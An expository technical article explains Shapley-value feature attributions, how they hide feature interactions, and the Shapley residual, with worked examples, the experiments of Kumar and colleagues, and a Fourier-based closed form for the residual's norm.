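# Testing for and approximating the feature interactions that Shapley values leave out

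## How Shapley values divide credit, and what they lose when features interact

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes in numbers that describe a case, called features (such as a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol), and outputs a prediction, such as the patient's risk of heart disease. Most modern models are too complicated for anyone to tell from the formula why the model made a prediction. One way to explain a prediction is feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its share in that prediction. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is among the most widely used of these methods. Its scores are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

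A Shapley attribution assigns each feature one number, and the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average output. The format is easy to read, but it fits best when each feature acts on its own. Often features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Shapley residual, which measures what the attribution loses when features interact.

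### Games, coalitions and the Shapley value

A cooperative game has d players and a function v that gives a value to every subset of them. Each subset is called a coalition, and v(S) is what coalition S can achieve without the other players. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the example of a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law. One party holds 35 seats and five small parties hold 13 each. The value v(S) is 1 if the parties in S together hold a majority, and 0 if not.

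The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S without i is the value that i adds by joining:

Δ_i(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

It depends on who is already there. The large party adds nothing to one small party, since 48 seats are still a minority, and nothing to four, since they already have 52. It does turn two or three small parties into a majority. To average over such cases, imagine that the players arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely. The Shapley value of i is the average of what i adds on arrival. The large party tips the balance when it arrives third or fourth out of six, so its Shapley value is 1/3, and the small parties get 2/15 each. As a formula,

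φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · Δ_i(S)

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without i, and |S| is the number of members of S. The weight in brackets is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Lloyd Shapley arrived at this rule from axioms. In *A value for n-person games*, which first appeared in 1953, he wrote down conditions for a division of the payoff and proved that only one rule meets them all. Textbooks now usually list four:

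- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of all the players together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of the shares in those two, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the shares by it.

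(Shapley counted three, because he folded efficiency and the dummy property into one.)

The first three axioms are easy to defend as fair. Linearity is harder to defend that way, and Serrano describes its main part, additivity, as the axiom with the least normative content, a mathematical property that keeps the solution simple to compute. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that, in machine learning, adding two games seems reasonable when the models behind them are additive but has no obvious meaning otherwise. They also show that the axiom can't simply be dropped, because without it a rule could give the same share to every feature that matters at all, which would be useless even for a linear model.

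### From a model to a game

When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the players are the features. The value v(S) of a coalition S is the model's expected output when the features in S keep their observed values and the rest vary. This is the prediction when S contains every feature, and the model's average output when S is empty. Subtracting that average from every v(S) gives the empty coalition a value of 0.

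The absent features can vary in two ways. The interventional value function draws them from the data without regard to the fixed ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional value function draws them only from cases that agree with the fixed ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose a model uses height and weight to make a prediction for someone who is 195 cm tall. When only height is in the coalition, the interventional function combines 195 cm with the weights of the whole population, including those of very light people. The conditional function combines it only with the weights of people who are that tall.

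*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) notes that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, which the paper calls "observational", but used the interventional version to approximate it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that the Python package shap implements the interventional version. The two value functions agree when the features are statistically independent. Otherwise, the Shapley values generally differ, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, rank the value function among the most consequential choices in the method.

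An example from Kumar and colleagues (2021) illustrates how interventional and conditional Shapley values differ. The model is x1 + 3·x2, evaluated at the input (1, 1), and both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α. The interventional Shapley values are 1 and 3, the model's own coefficients. In the conditional game, fixing x1 at 1 also moves the expected value of x2 from 0 to α, so v({1}) = 1 + 3α. Similarly, v({2}) = 3 + α, and the two features together have value 4. The conditional Shapley values are therefore 1 + α and 3 − α. As α approaches 1, each feature gets about 2, although x2 has three times the weight of x1 in the model. Feature x1 adds 1 + 3α if it comes first and 1 − α if it comes second, so the correlation in the data makes the features interact in this game even though they do not interact in the model.

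Kumar and colleagues (2020) call the choice between conditional and interventional games a catch-22. An exact conditional game requires knowing 2^d distributions, and it can credit a feature that has no effect on the output if that feature helps predict one that does. An interventional game requires running the model on inputs that could never occur. For example, if a dataset's third feature is always the product of the first two, fixing the first two and redrawing the third produces inputs where the third is not their product. The attribution still includes the model's outputs on those inputs, even though training did not constrain them.

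Some methods use a single reference input instead of a distribution, and whether features interact can then depend on the reference. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the model x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), neither feature changes the output without the other, so each gets a credit of 1/2. With the reference (1, 0), only x2 differs from the input, so x2 gets the full credit of 1 and the features don't interact. An interaction is therefore always specific to a game, with a particular input and treatment of absent features.

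### Two models with the same attribution

The running example comes from Kumar and colleagues (2021). The model is f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The features have mean 0 and are independent, so the interventional and conditional games are the same. If x2 or x3 is absent, the product averages to 0, so the term 2·x2·x3 contributes only to coalitions that contain both. The table compares the values of all eight coalitions with those for a simpler model, x1 + x2 + x3, at the same input.

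| Coalition S | v(S) for x1 + 2·x2·x3 | v(S) for x1 + x2 + x3 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 |
| {3} | 0 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 3 |

In the right-hand column, every feature adds 1 to every coalition. A game where each feature's marginal contribution is the same in all coalitions is called additive (game theorists also call it inessential). The value of a coalition is then the sum of its features' individual values, and the Shapley value of feature i is v({i}). Here each feature gets 1, and these Shapley values are enough to recover the value of every coalition.

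The left-hand column takes a little more work. Feature x1 still adds 1 everywhere, so φ_1 = 1. Feature x2 adds 0 to the empty coalition and to {1}, but 2 to {3} and to {1, 3}. For three players the weights of these four coalitions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

φ_2 = (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·0 + (1/6)·2 + (1/3)·2 = 1

By symmetry, φ_3 = 1 as well. Both models get the attribution (1, 1, 1), although in the first model x2 always adds either 0 or 2.

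The difference matters when someone wants to predict the effect of changing an input. Raising x2 from 1 to 2 increases the additive model's output from 3 to 4, but increases the other model's output from 3 to 5. Raising x1 by the same amount gives 4 in both. This difference isn't visible in the attribution, but it is visible in the residuals, which are all zero for the additive model and zero only for x1 in x1 + 2·x2·x3.

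If a model f is additive, meaning it is a sum of functions of one feature each, the interventional Shapley value of a feature is that feature's own term minus that term's average. Günther and colleagues add the converse: if every feature's Shapley value depends on that feature alone, at all inputs, the model is additive. The condition must hold at all inputs because a model with interactions can still yield an additive game at a single input. The running example does so at (1, 0, 1), where x2 equals its mean and the product is 0 in every coalition.

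### How a joint effect gets split

There is a second way to write a game that makes the loss easier to see. The Möbius coefficient m(T), also called the Harsanyi dividend, is the part of the value that appears only when all the features in T are present together. For a single feature (with the empty coalition at 0) it is m({i}) = v({i}). For a pair, one takes the pair's value and subtracts what each member achieves alone:

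m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j})

In general, m(T) is the sum of v(L) over all subsets L of T, with a plus sign if |T| − |L| is even and a minus sign if it is odd. Adding up m(T) over all subsets T of S gives back v(S), so the coefficients hold the same information as the game, sorted by which features act together. A game is additive exactly when all coefficients for sets of two or more features are zero.

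The eight numbers of the running example reduce to two nonzero coefficients, m({1}) = 1 and m({2, 3}) = 2, one for each term of the formula. The Shapley value in these terms is

φ_i = Σ m(T) / |T|, over all T that contain i

Shapley values split each joint effect equally among the features that produce it. So x2 and x3 each get 1 from their joint effect of 2, and this 1 is indistinguishable from the 1 that x1 contributes alone. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer example, x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, again with independent features of mean 0. At (1, 1, 1), x1 gets 1 from its own term, 1/2 from x1·x2 and 1/3 from x1·x2·x3, for a total of 11/6.

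Sarpong and Commey explain why the four axioms rule out any division of joint effects other than the equal split. In a game with value 1 for coalitions that contain all of T and 0 for the others, players outside T add nothing, so they get 0 by the dummy axiom. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they get 1/|T| each by symmetry and efficiency. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, with the Möbius coefficients as weights, so by linearity each coefficient is split equally among the players in its set.

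Equal division can look odd when changes to the features affect the output by different amounts. Kumar and colleagues (2020) show that for a model that multiplies d independent features of mean 0, every feature gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value. At the input (1, 10), the product of two features is 10, so each gets 5. Raising the first feature by one unit adds 10 to the output, while raising the second by one adds 1.

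### Effects that cancel

Möbius coefficients can be negative, and then a feature's own effect and its share of a joint effect may cancel. Kumar and colleagues (2021) construct an admissions rule that uses only an applicant's gender g and department d:

f(g, d) = g + d − 2dg

Here g is −1 for male applicants and 1 for all others, d is 1 or −1 for the two departments, and the school admits an applicant if f is above 0. The applicant (1, 1) scores 0 and is rejected, while a male applicant to the same department scores 2 and is admitted.

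If g and d are independent with mean 0, then gender alone has value 1, department alone has value 1, and the two together have value 0. The Möbius coefficients are 1, 1 and −2, so each feature gets 1 − 2/2 = 0. Gender's marginal contribution is 1 when department is absent and −1 when it is present, which averages to 0. An auditor who looked only at the Shapley values would not see that the decision depended on gender. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which guarantees that a feature without influence gets 0 but allows a feature with a lot of influence to get 0 too.

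The rule is contrived, but trained models show related effects. Fumagalli and colleagues gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a language model that scores the sentiment of film reviews. On its own, the word "but" lowered the score, yet its Shapley value was positive because of strong positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable". In a heart-disease model, Günther and colleagues plotted the Shapley value of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The plot rose with age, yet when they varied only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age could also change the Shapley values of all the other features, which the plot for age leaves out.

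A different average over coalitions would help only in part. In the running example, x2 adds 0 to the empty coalition, against 1 in the additive model, which is enough to tell the two models apart. But *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) shows a limit shared by all averages of marginal contributions that weight coalitions by size alone, including the Shapley value. Even together, they determine only the sum, for each feature and set size, of the Möbius coefficients of the sets of that size containing the feature. An example is the pair of models x1·x2 + x3·x4 and x2·x3 + x1·x4 at (1, 1, 1, 1), with independent features of mean 0. In both models, each feature belongs to exactly one interacting pair, with coefficient 1, so no such average can tell the models apart, even though different features interact.

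Recovering the interactions that Shapley values leave out requires going back to the game v, which has a value for each of the 2^d subsets of d features. Kumar and colleagues (2021) computed their residuals from all 2^d values, which takes over a million evaluations for 20 features and over a billion for 30, and they put the practical limit in that range. They left for future work how to identify efficiently whether a particular residual is nonzero, meaning that the feature interacts with at least one other, and how to approximate properties of the residual that capture all of a feature's non-linear interactions.

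## The Shapley residual and its exact computation

A game with three features has eight coalitions, which form the corners of a cube. The empty and full coalitions sit at opposite corners, and an edge joins any two coalitions that differ by a single feature. With d features, the cube becomes a hypercube with 2^d corners. Each corner S has the value v(S), and the edge from S to S ∪ {i} has the marginal contribution Δ_i(S).

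Each feature has its own 2^(d−1) parallel edges. In the running example, x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), each feature has four. The edges of x1 all have the value 1, while those of x2 have the values 0, 0, 2 and 2. A feature's Shapley value is the weighted average of its four edge values. To measure what this averaging loses, Kumar and co-authors used a decomposition from Stern and Tettenhorst's *Hodge Decomposition and the Shapley Value of a Cooperative Game* (2017).

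### Edge values that no game can produce

For any game, we can add up the differences in value along a path of edges from the empty coalition to another corner. The intermediate values cancel, so the sum depends only on where the path starts and ends. Around a closed loop, the sum is zero.

The list ∇v contains the differences of v on all edges, and ∇_2 v keeps only the marginal contributions of x2, with 0 on the edges of the other features. Since x1 interacts with nothing, it is enough to look at the face of the cube with the corners ∅, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. From ∅ to {2, 3}, the values of ∇_2 v are 0 and 0 on the route through {2}, and 0 and 2 on the route through {3}. A game with these differences would need to have both the value 0 and the value 2 at {2, 3}, so there is no such game.

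Stern and Tettenhorst prove that every ∇_i v consists of the differences of some game exactly when v is additive, so whenever features interact, at least one ∇_i v does not match the differences of any game.

### The closest game for each feature

When no game fits exactly, one can still look for the closest. For each feature i, Stern and Tettenhorst define v_i as the game with v_i(∅) = 0 that minimises the sum of squared gaps over all edges:

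v_i = argmin_u ‖∇u − ∇_i v‖²

The sum includes the edges of the other features, where ∇_i v is 0. So v_i should come as close as a single game can to rising by i's marginal contribution when i joins and staying constant when any other feature joins.

For x2 on the square, write a, b and c for the unknown values at {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. The sum to minimise is

a² + b² + (c − a)² + (c − b − 2)²

Setting the three derivatives to zero gives c = 2a, c = 2b + 2 and 2c = a + b + 2. The solution is a = 1/2, b = −1/2 and c = 1. The same calculation for x3 gives the mirror image.

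| Coalition | v | v_2 | v_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| {3} | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, v_2 and v_3 add up to v, and the last row contains the Shapley values. Both facts hold in general. A least-squares fit of this kind is a linear projection, so the fit to a sum is the sum of the fits. The lists ∇_i v add up to ∇v, and v fits ∇v perfectly, so the games v_i add up to v. If a feature never adds anything, its list is all zeros and so is its game. Relabelling the features relabels the games in the same way. The values of the v_i at the full coalition therefore satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

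When x1 is included again, its game v_1 is 1 on every coalition that contains x1 and 0 on all others. The games v_2 and v_3 keep the values in the table whether or not x1 is present.

At the minimum, the values of v_i satisfy one equation per coalition:

d · v_i(S) − (sum of v_i over the d neighbours of S) = v(S) − v(S with i added or removed)

At {2, 3} on the square, the left side is 2·1 − (1/2 − 1/2) = 2, and the right side is v({2, 3}) − v({3}) = 2. Stern and Tettenhorst also solve these equations in closed form. For a coalition S without i, let

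u_i(S ∪ {i}) = 1/(d · 2^d) · Σ_T w(k) · Δ_i(T)

w(k) = [C(d, k+1) + … + C(d, d)] / C(d−1, k)

where T runs over all coalitions without i, k is the number of features that belong to only one of S and T, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. Set u_i(S) = −u_i(S ∪ {i}), and v_i is then u_i minus its value at the empty coalition. On the square, w(0) = 3 and w(1) = 1, so u_2({2}) = (3·0 + 1·2)/8 = 1/4 and u_2({2, 3}) = (1·0 + 3·2)/8 = 3/4. Subtracting u_2(∅) = −1/4 gives 1/2 and 1, as before. The formula replaces the solver but saves no evaluations, because it needs every marginal contribution of i.

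### Values at partial coalitions

The value v_2({3}) is −1/2 even though {3} does not contain x2. *Axiomatic and Probabilistic Foundations for the Hodge-Theoretic Shapley Value* (Lim, 2021) interprets these values using a random walk that starts at the empty coalition. At each step the walk picks a feature at random, which joins the coalition if it is absent and leaves if it is present. When feature i joins, its total increases by its marginal contribution to the other features then present. When it leaves, its total decreases by its marginal contribution to the features that remain. Then v_i(S) is i's expected total when the walk first reaches S.

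On the square, three quarters of the walks reach {3} directly from the empty coalition, with a balance of 0 for x2. The other quarter arrive through {2} and {2, 3}. On these walks, x2 gains 0 by joining the empty coalition and loses 2 by leaving {2, 3}, for a balance of −2. The average balance is therefore (1/4)·(−2) = −1/2.

*Hodge Allocation for Cooperative Rewards* (Lim, 2022) also characterises the games v_i by axioms. Extending the four Shapley axioms to all coalitions does not seem to be enough to determine the v_i uniquely, so the paper adds a fifth axiom, called reflection. It requires that when another feature j joins a coalition, v_i changes by opposite amounts depending on whether i is present. In the table, adding x3 changes v_2 by −1/2 when x2 is absent and by +1/2 when x2 is present. The v_i are the only games that satisfy all five axioms.

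Stern and Tettenhorst show that giving the edges in the least-squares problem weights that depend on coalition size changes the games' other values but still gives the Shapley values at the full coalition. In their example, one player has a left-hand glove, two have a right-hand glove, and a pair is worth 1. With equal weights, the game for the left glove's owner has the value 5/12 when that player is alone. If each edge's weight is instead one more than the size of the coalition it starts from, that value is 16/31. The value at the full coalition is 2/3 in both cases. The Shapley residual uses equal weights, so its size depends partly on that convention, but whether it is zero does not, because an exact fit is exact under any positive weights.

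### What the fit leaves over

The Shapley residual of feature i, as Kumar and colleagues define it, is the gap that remains on each edge after the best fit:

r_i = ∇_i v − ∇v_i

It is a vector with one entry for every edge of the hypercube, including the edges of the other features. In the running example, where the hypercube is a square, the entries are as follows.

| Edge | ∇_2 v | Difference of v_2 | r_2 | r_3 |
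|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ to {2} | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| {3} to {2, 3} | 2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| ∅ to {3} | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| {2} to {2, 3} | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

The entries of r_2 form a current around the square. If we go from ∅ to {3}, {2, 3}, {2} and back to ∅, flipping the sign on edges we walk backwards, each of the four entries is +1/2. They add up to 2, the same total as the values in ∇_2 v around this loop. The differences of any game add up to zero around a loop, so v_2 can't account for any of that total, and least squares spreads it evenly over the four edges.

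The loop total on this square is also the Möbius coefficient m({2, 3}). In any game with just two features, each residual entry is therefore plus or minus a quarter of their joint effect. The previous section gave two such games. In the admissions rule g + d − 2dg, the joint effect at (1, 1) is −2. Gender has a Shapley value of 0, but its residual has four entries of size 1/2, so its norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is 1. In the conditional game for x1 + 3·x2 at (1, 1) with correlation α, the joint effect is 4 − (1 + 3α) − (3 + α) = −4α. For positive α, the entries have size α and the norm is 2α, as Kumar and colleagues report for both features.

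In the full cube of the running example, the square appears twice, once without x1 and once with it. So r_2 has eight entries of size 1/2 and zeros on the four edges of x1. All entries of r_1 are zero.

r_i is zero exactly when feature i adds the same amount to every coalition, which means it interacts with no other feature. The game is additive exactly when every r_i is zero.

For a group of features S, Kumar and colleagues define r_S as the sum of its members' residuals. In the running example, r_2 and r_3 are both nonzero but cancel on every edge, so r_{2,3} = 0. This means that x2 and x3 interact with each other and with nothing outside the pair. In general, r_S = 0 exactly when every coalition C splits cleanly into the part inside S and the part outside:

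v(C) = v(C ∩ S) + v(C \ S)

The paper's printed definition requires this only when C contains all of S, which is too weak. For example, x1·x3 − x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with independent features of mean 0, meets the weaker condition for S = {1, 2}. The full coalition is the only one that contains S and another feature, and its value is 0, as are the values of {1, 2} and {3}. But x1 and x2 both interact with x3, in opposite directions, and r_S is not zero.

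The residuals of all d features sum to zero because the games v_i sum to v. The residual of a group is therefore the negative of the residual of the remaining features. With three features, checking that r_{2,3} = 0 is the same as checking that r_1 = 0.

### What a zero residual implies about the model and the data

Suppose that a model splits into two parts with no feature in common, f(x) = g(x_S) + h(x_rest). Under the interventional value function, adding the whole group S to any coalition T of other features changes the value by

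g(x_S) − E[g(X_S)]

where x_S is the observed input. T does not appear in this expression. Kumar and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that r_S is then zero at every input. Under the conditional value function, they need a further assumption, that the features in S are statistically independent of the rest (Lemma 2). Otherwise, fixing the features in T already moves the expected value of g before S joins.

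By the contrapositives of the two lemmas, a nonzero interventional residual proves that the model contains an interaction between S and the other features. A nonzero conditional residual proves that there is an interaction in the model, a dependence in the data, or both, but the residual alone doesn't show which.

One expects a zero residual when the model has no interaction and, in the conditional case, the features are also independent. But a zero residual at a single input doesn't prove that there is no interaction, as the running example at (1, 0, 1) showed. It can also miss dependence. Suppose the model is x1 − x2, the input is (1, 1), and both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α. In the conditional game, x1 alone has the value 1 − α, x2 alone has α − 1, and the two together have 0. The single values add up to the joint one, so both residuals are zero however strong the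 correlation. Ruling out an interaction in the model would require zero interventional residuals at all inputs.

### The algorithm and its cost

Algorithm 1 of Kumar and colleagues computes the residual and the Shapley value of feature i together:

1. Evaluate v on all 2^d coalitions and form ∇_i v, with zeros on the edges of the other features.
2. Find the game v_i that minimises ‖∇_i v − ∇v_i‖².
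3. Compute the differences ∇v_i.
4. Return the residual ∇_i v − ∇v_i, and the Shapley value as v_i at the full coalition minus v_i at the empty one.

The subtraction in the last step makes it unnecessary to force v_i(∅) to be 0 while solving, since adding a constant to a game changes none of its differences. The same evaluations serve every feature, but each feature needs its own least-squares fit. (The last one comes free, because the games v_i sum to v.)

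The least-squares problem is large but simple. Each equation corresponds to one edge and involves only the two corners at its ends, so the matrix is sparse, with nearly all entries zero. The problem is also well-conditioned, so small errors in the inputs do not grow into large errors in the solution. Kumar and colleagues solve it with LSQR, an iterative method for sparse problems that Christopher Paige and Michael Saunders published in 1982.

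The size of the hypercube limits the method, which stops being practical between 20 features, where the hypercube has about 10 million edges, and 30, where it has about 16 billion. At 30 features, storing a single residual would take about 129 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. Computing the value of one coalition may also require many runs of the model, because that value is an average over the absent features. SHAP software reduces the computation by evaluating only some of the coalitions. Kumar and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, nobody can bound how far the resulting estimates are from the true Shapley values.

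A vector with millions of entries is too long to read, so the experiments report one number per feature, the scaled norm. This is the norm of the residual divided by the norm of "the discrete gradient vector", which could mean ∇v, with the marginal contributions of all features, or ∇_i v, with only those of feature i. In the running example, the norm of r_2 is √2, that of ∇_2 v is √8 and that of ∇v is √20, so the scaled norm of x2 is 0.5 using ∇_2 v and about 0.32 using ∇v.

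### Residuals of trained models

Kumar and colleagues tried the residual on three prediction tasks, each time with the interventional game and 1,000 test cases. In their main example, the task is to predict whether anyone is in an office room, using a dataset of 20,560 measurements from the room. They trained a decision tree of depth 3 on three quarters of the data, using only the light level and the hour. On the remaining data, the tree's area under the ROC curve was 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They estimated the value of each coalition from 50 background rows.

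The light level had a small residual in most cases, but a larger one in a cluster of cases with moderate light. One of these cases has a light level of 320 at 10 o'clock. Its game has only four values, each a predicted probability that the room is occupied.

| Features fixed | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 0.24 |
| light | 0.40 |
| hour | 0.25 |
| light and hour | 0.01 |

If the hour is unknown, a light level of 320 raises the prediction by 0.16. If the hour is known to be 10, the same light level lowers it by 0.24. The Shapley value of light is the average of the two, −0.04, which looks like a feature of little importance. The joint effect is 0.01 − 0.40 − 0.25 + 0.24 = −0.40, so the residual has four entries of size 0.10 and a norm of 0.20. The norm of light's own two marginal contributions is 0.29. Most of what light does in this case therefore depends on the hour. (The text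 of the paper gives the prediction for these cases as 0.25, but the differences in its diagram add up only with 0.01.)

This experiment is the most convincing of the three because the game is small enough to check the interaction directly. In the other two, Kumar and colleagues had to infer the interactions from residual plots.

One of these used data on 9,932 people from NHANES, a US health survey, with follow-up on deaths. The team trained a survival model of 5,000 boosted trees on seven variables, including age, sex and systolic blood pressure. It ranked people by risk with a concordance of 0.825, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Seven features give 128 coalitions, and the team averaged over 100 background cases, so explaining one person takes up to 12,800 runs of the model. The Shapley value of blood pressure rose with the reading, as expected, but its residual was high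 for middle-aged people whatever their reading. Being male raised the predicted risk at all ages, and the residual of sex was high for middle-aged men. From the two plots, the team suggested that blood pressure, sex and age may interact in the model. That is a reasonable guess, but a single feature's residual does not show which features it interacts with. The residual of the group {blood pressure, sex, age} would have tested whether the three interact only among themselves, but the team computed residuals only for single features.

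The third experiment used the Adult Income dataset, which contains 1994 census records of 48,842 people. The model, a random forest of 10 trees, predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.857. The team used 25 background cases. The Shapley values of sex were close to 0 for both men and women, though they varied more among women. The residuals differed much more clearly between the two groups. They were low for almost all men, but among women almost only for those married to a civilian spouse who was not absent. However, a high scaled norm doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. If the denominator contains only the feature's own marginal contributions, the ratio can be high even when all of them are tiny, so one should read it alongside the unscaled norm.

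None of the experiments compares the residual with another method. Kumar and colleagues argue that there is no clear objective to compare against, since the residual isn't meant as an explanation in its own right.

### Whether people can use residuals

The residual is meant to serve as a warning attached to a Shapley value. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues left open whether it would improve decisions. They called for studies with people, because practitioners might find residuals as hard to understand as Shapley values and could do harm by misreading them.

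There seems to be no published user study of Shapley residuals. The nearest evidence comes from *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, in which Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, review cases using a model's score. Some reviews also included a bar chart of Shapley values, computed in one of eight ways, while others had no explanation. Across 3,735 reviews, none of the eight versions made decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made participants more confident. No participant saw a residual, so it remains unclear whether a warning about interactions would restrain that confidence or add to it by making people feel better informed.

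Some evidence suggests that displays of interactions are hard to read even for specialists. In *FINCH*, Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) tested a visual tool that adds features one at a time and plots how the prediction changes. One optional view splits each change into the new feature's own effect and its interaction with the features already added. All five machine-learning experts struggled with that view, although three felt they understood it in the end. The sample is very small, but the participants were experts who had a guided introduction, and the scaled norm of a residual is more abstract than a plot.

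A simpler display might work better. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) proposes separating a feature's effect on its own from its effect in the context of the other features. For the light level in the office, that would mean showing +0.16 and −0.24 instead of −0.04. Both numbers are in the same units as the prediction, and readers can see the change of sign without knowing about hypercubes.

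## The size of the residual as a sum of squared interactions

Kumar and colleagues summarized each residual by its norm, which they computed with a least-squares fit over the whole hypercube. The squared norm also has a closed form as a weighted sum of squared interactions, so one can estimate the size of a residual without computing the residual itself.

We can measure the size of the residual with Fourier coefficients because they divide the game into perpendicular pieces, whose squared lengths add up. Möbius coefficients don't work for this purpose because they describe overlapping pieces, so the sum of their squares is not a squared length.

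### Fourier coefficients

For a set of features T, let χ_T(S) be +1 if the coalition S contains an even number of members of T, and −1 if it contains an odd number. The Fourier coefficient of T is the average of v(S) times this sign over all coalitions:

v̂(T) = (1/2^d) · Σ_S v(S) · χ_T(S)

In the running example, x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the eight values in the order of the first table are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The coalitions with exactly one of x2 and x3 get a minus sign, so

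v̂({2, 3}) = (0 + 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 − 1 + 2 + 3)/8 = 1/2

The other coefficients follow in the same way.

| Set T | v̂(T) for x1 + 2·x2·x3 | v̂(T) for x1 + x2 + x3 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 3/2 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | −1/2 each | −1/2 each |
| {2, 3} | 1/2 | 0 |
| all others | 0 | 0 |

The average of χ_T·χ_U over all coalitions is 1 if T = U and 0 otherwise. So v(S) is the sum of v̂(T)·χ_T(S) over all T, and the average of v(S)² over all coalitions is the sum of the squared coefficients v̂(T)² (Parseval's identity).

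Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, give the conversion from Möbius coefficients:

v̂(T) = (−1)^|T| · Σ m(K)/2^|K|, over all K that contain T

The joint effect m({2, 3}) = 2 therefore adds 2/4 = 1/2, up to sign, to the coefficients of {2, 3}, {2}, {3} and the empty set. Because a set's joint effect contributes to the coefficients of all its subsets, a nonzero v̂({2, 3}) can also come from an interaction among three or more features. For a pair, the coefficient is a quarter of the pair's joint effect, averaged over all coalitions of the other features. But feature i interacts with nothing if and only if every set that contains i and at least one other feature has a coefficient of zero.

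### The closed form

The squared norm of the residual is

‖r_i‖² = 2^(d+1) · Σ (1 − 1/|T|) · v̂(T)², over all T that contain i

There seems to be no published statement of this formula, but it follows from the decomposition of Stern and Tettenhorst in four steps.

1. Take the equation for v_i from the previous section, d·v_i(S) − (sum of v_i over the neighbours of S) = v(S) − v(S with i added or removed), and consider what each side does to a single function χ_T. Adding or removing a member of T flips its sign, and other features leave it alone. The left side therefore turns χ_T into 2|T|·χ_T. The right side turns it into 2·χ_T if T contains i, and into 0 if not.
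2. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives v̂_i(T) = v̂(T)/|T| for every T that contains i, and 0 for every other nonempty T. (The coefficient of the empty set only shifts v_i by a constant.) So the games v_i share each Fourier term equally among the features in T.
3. When i joins S, χ_T changes by −2·χ_T(S) if T contains i, and otherwise by 0. If we square the differences of v and add them up over the 2^(d−1) edges of i, the cross terms cancel. This leaves ‖∇_i v‖² = 2^(d+1) · Σ v̂(T)², over all T that contain i. The game v_i also changes along the edges of the other features in T, so each of its terms counts |T| times: ‖∇v_i‖² = 2^(d+1) · Σ |T| · (v̂(T)/|T|)² = 2^(d+1) · Σ v̂(T)²/|T|.
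4. A least-squares fit is perpendicular to what it leaves over. By Pythagoras, ‖r_i‖² = ‖∇_i v‖² − ‖∇v_i‖², which is the formula.

In the running example, {2, 3} is the only set of two or more features with a nonzero coefficient, so ‖r_2‖² = 16 · (1/2) · (1/4) = 2. This agrees with the eight entries of size 1/2 found earlier. Step 3 gives ‖∇_2 v‖² = 16 · (1/4 + 1/4) = 8, so the scaled norm ‖r_2‖/‖∇_2 v‖ is again √(2/8) = 1/2.

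The second check uses the conditional game for x1 + 3·x2 at (1, 1) with correlation α. Its joint effect is −4α, so v̂({1, 2}) = −α and ‖r_1‖² = 8 · (1/2) · α² = 4α². This agrees with the norm of 2α given earlier for positive α.

Both of these games contain only pairwise interactions, so they test only the weight 1/2. The glove game from the previous section also has a three-way term. For the owner of the left glove, the coefficients of {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} are all 1/8, and the formula gives 16 · (1/2 + 1/2 + 2/3)/64 = 5/12. Stern and Tettenhorst's table of v_1 gives the same result, since the squared norms of ∇_1 v and ∇v_1 are 3 and 31/12, which differ by 5/12.

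The formula also shows how large the scaled norm can be. With ∇_i v in the denominator, the square of the scaled norm is an average of the weights 1 − 1/|T|, in which each set T counts in proportion to v̂(T)². The square can't exceed 1 − 1/d, so the scaled norm is always below 1. With two features, its maximum is √(1/2), or about 0.71. In the office example, the scaled norm of the light level was 0.20/0.29, or about 0.69, which is close to the maximum.

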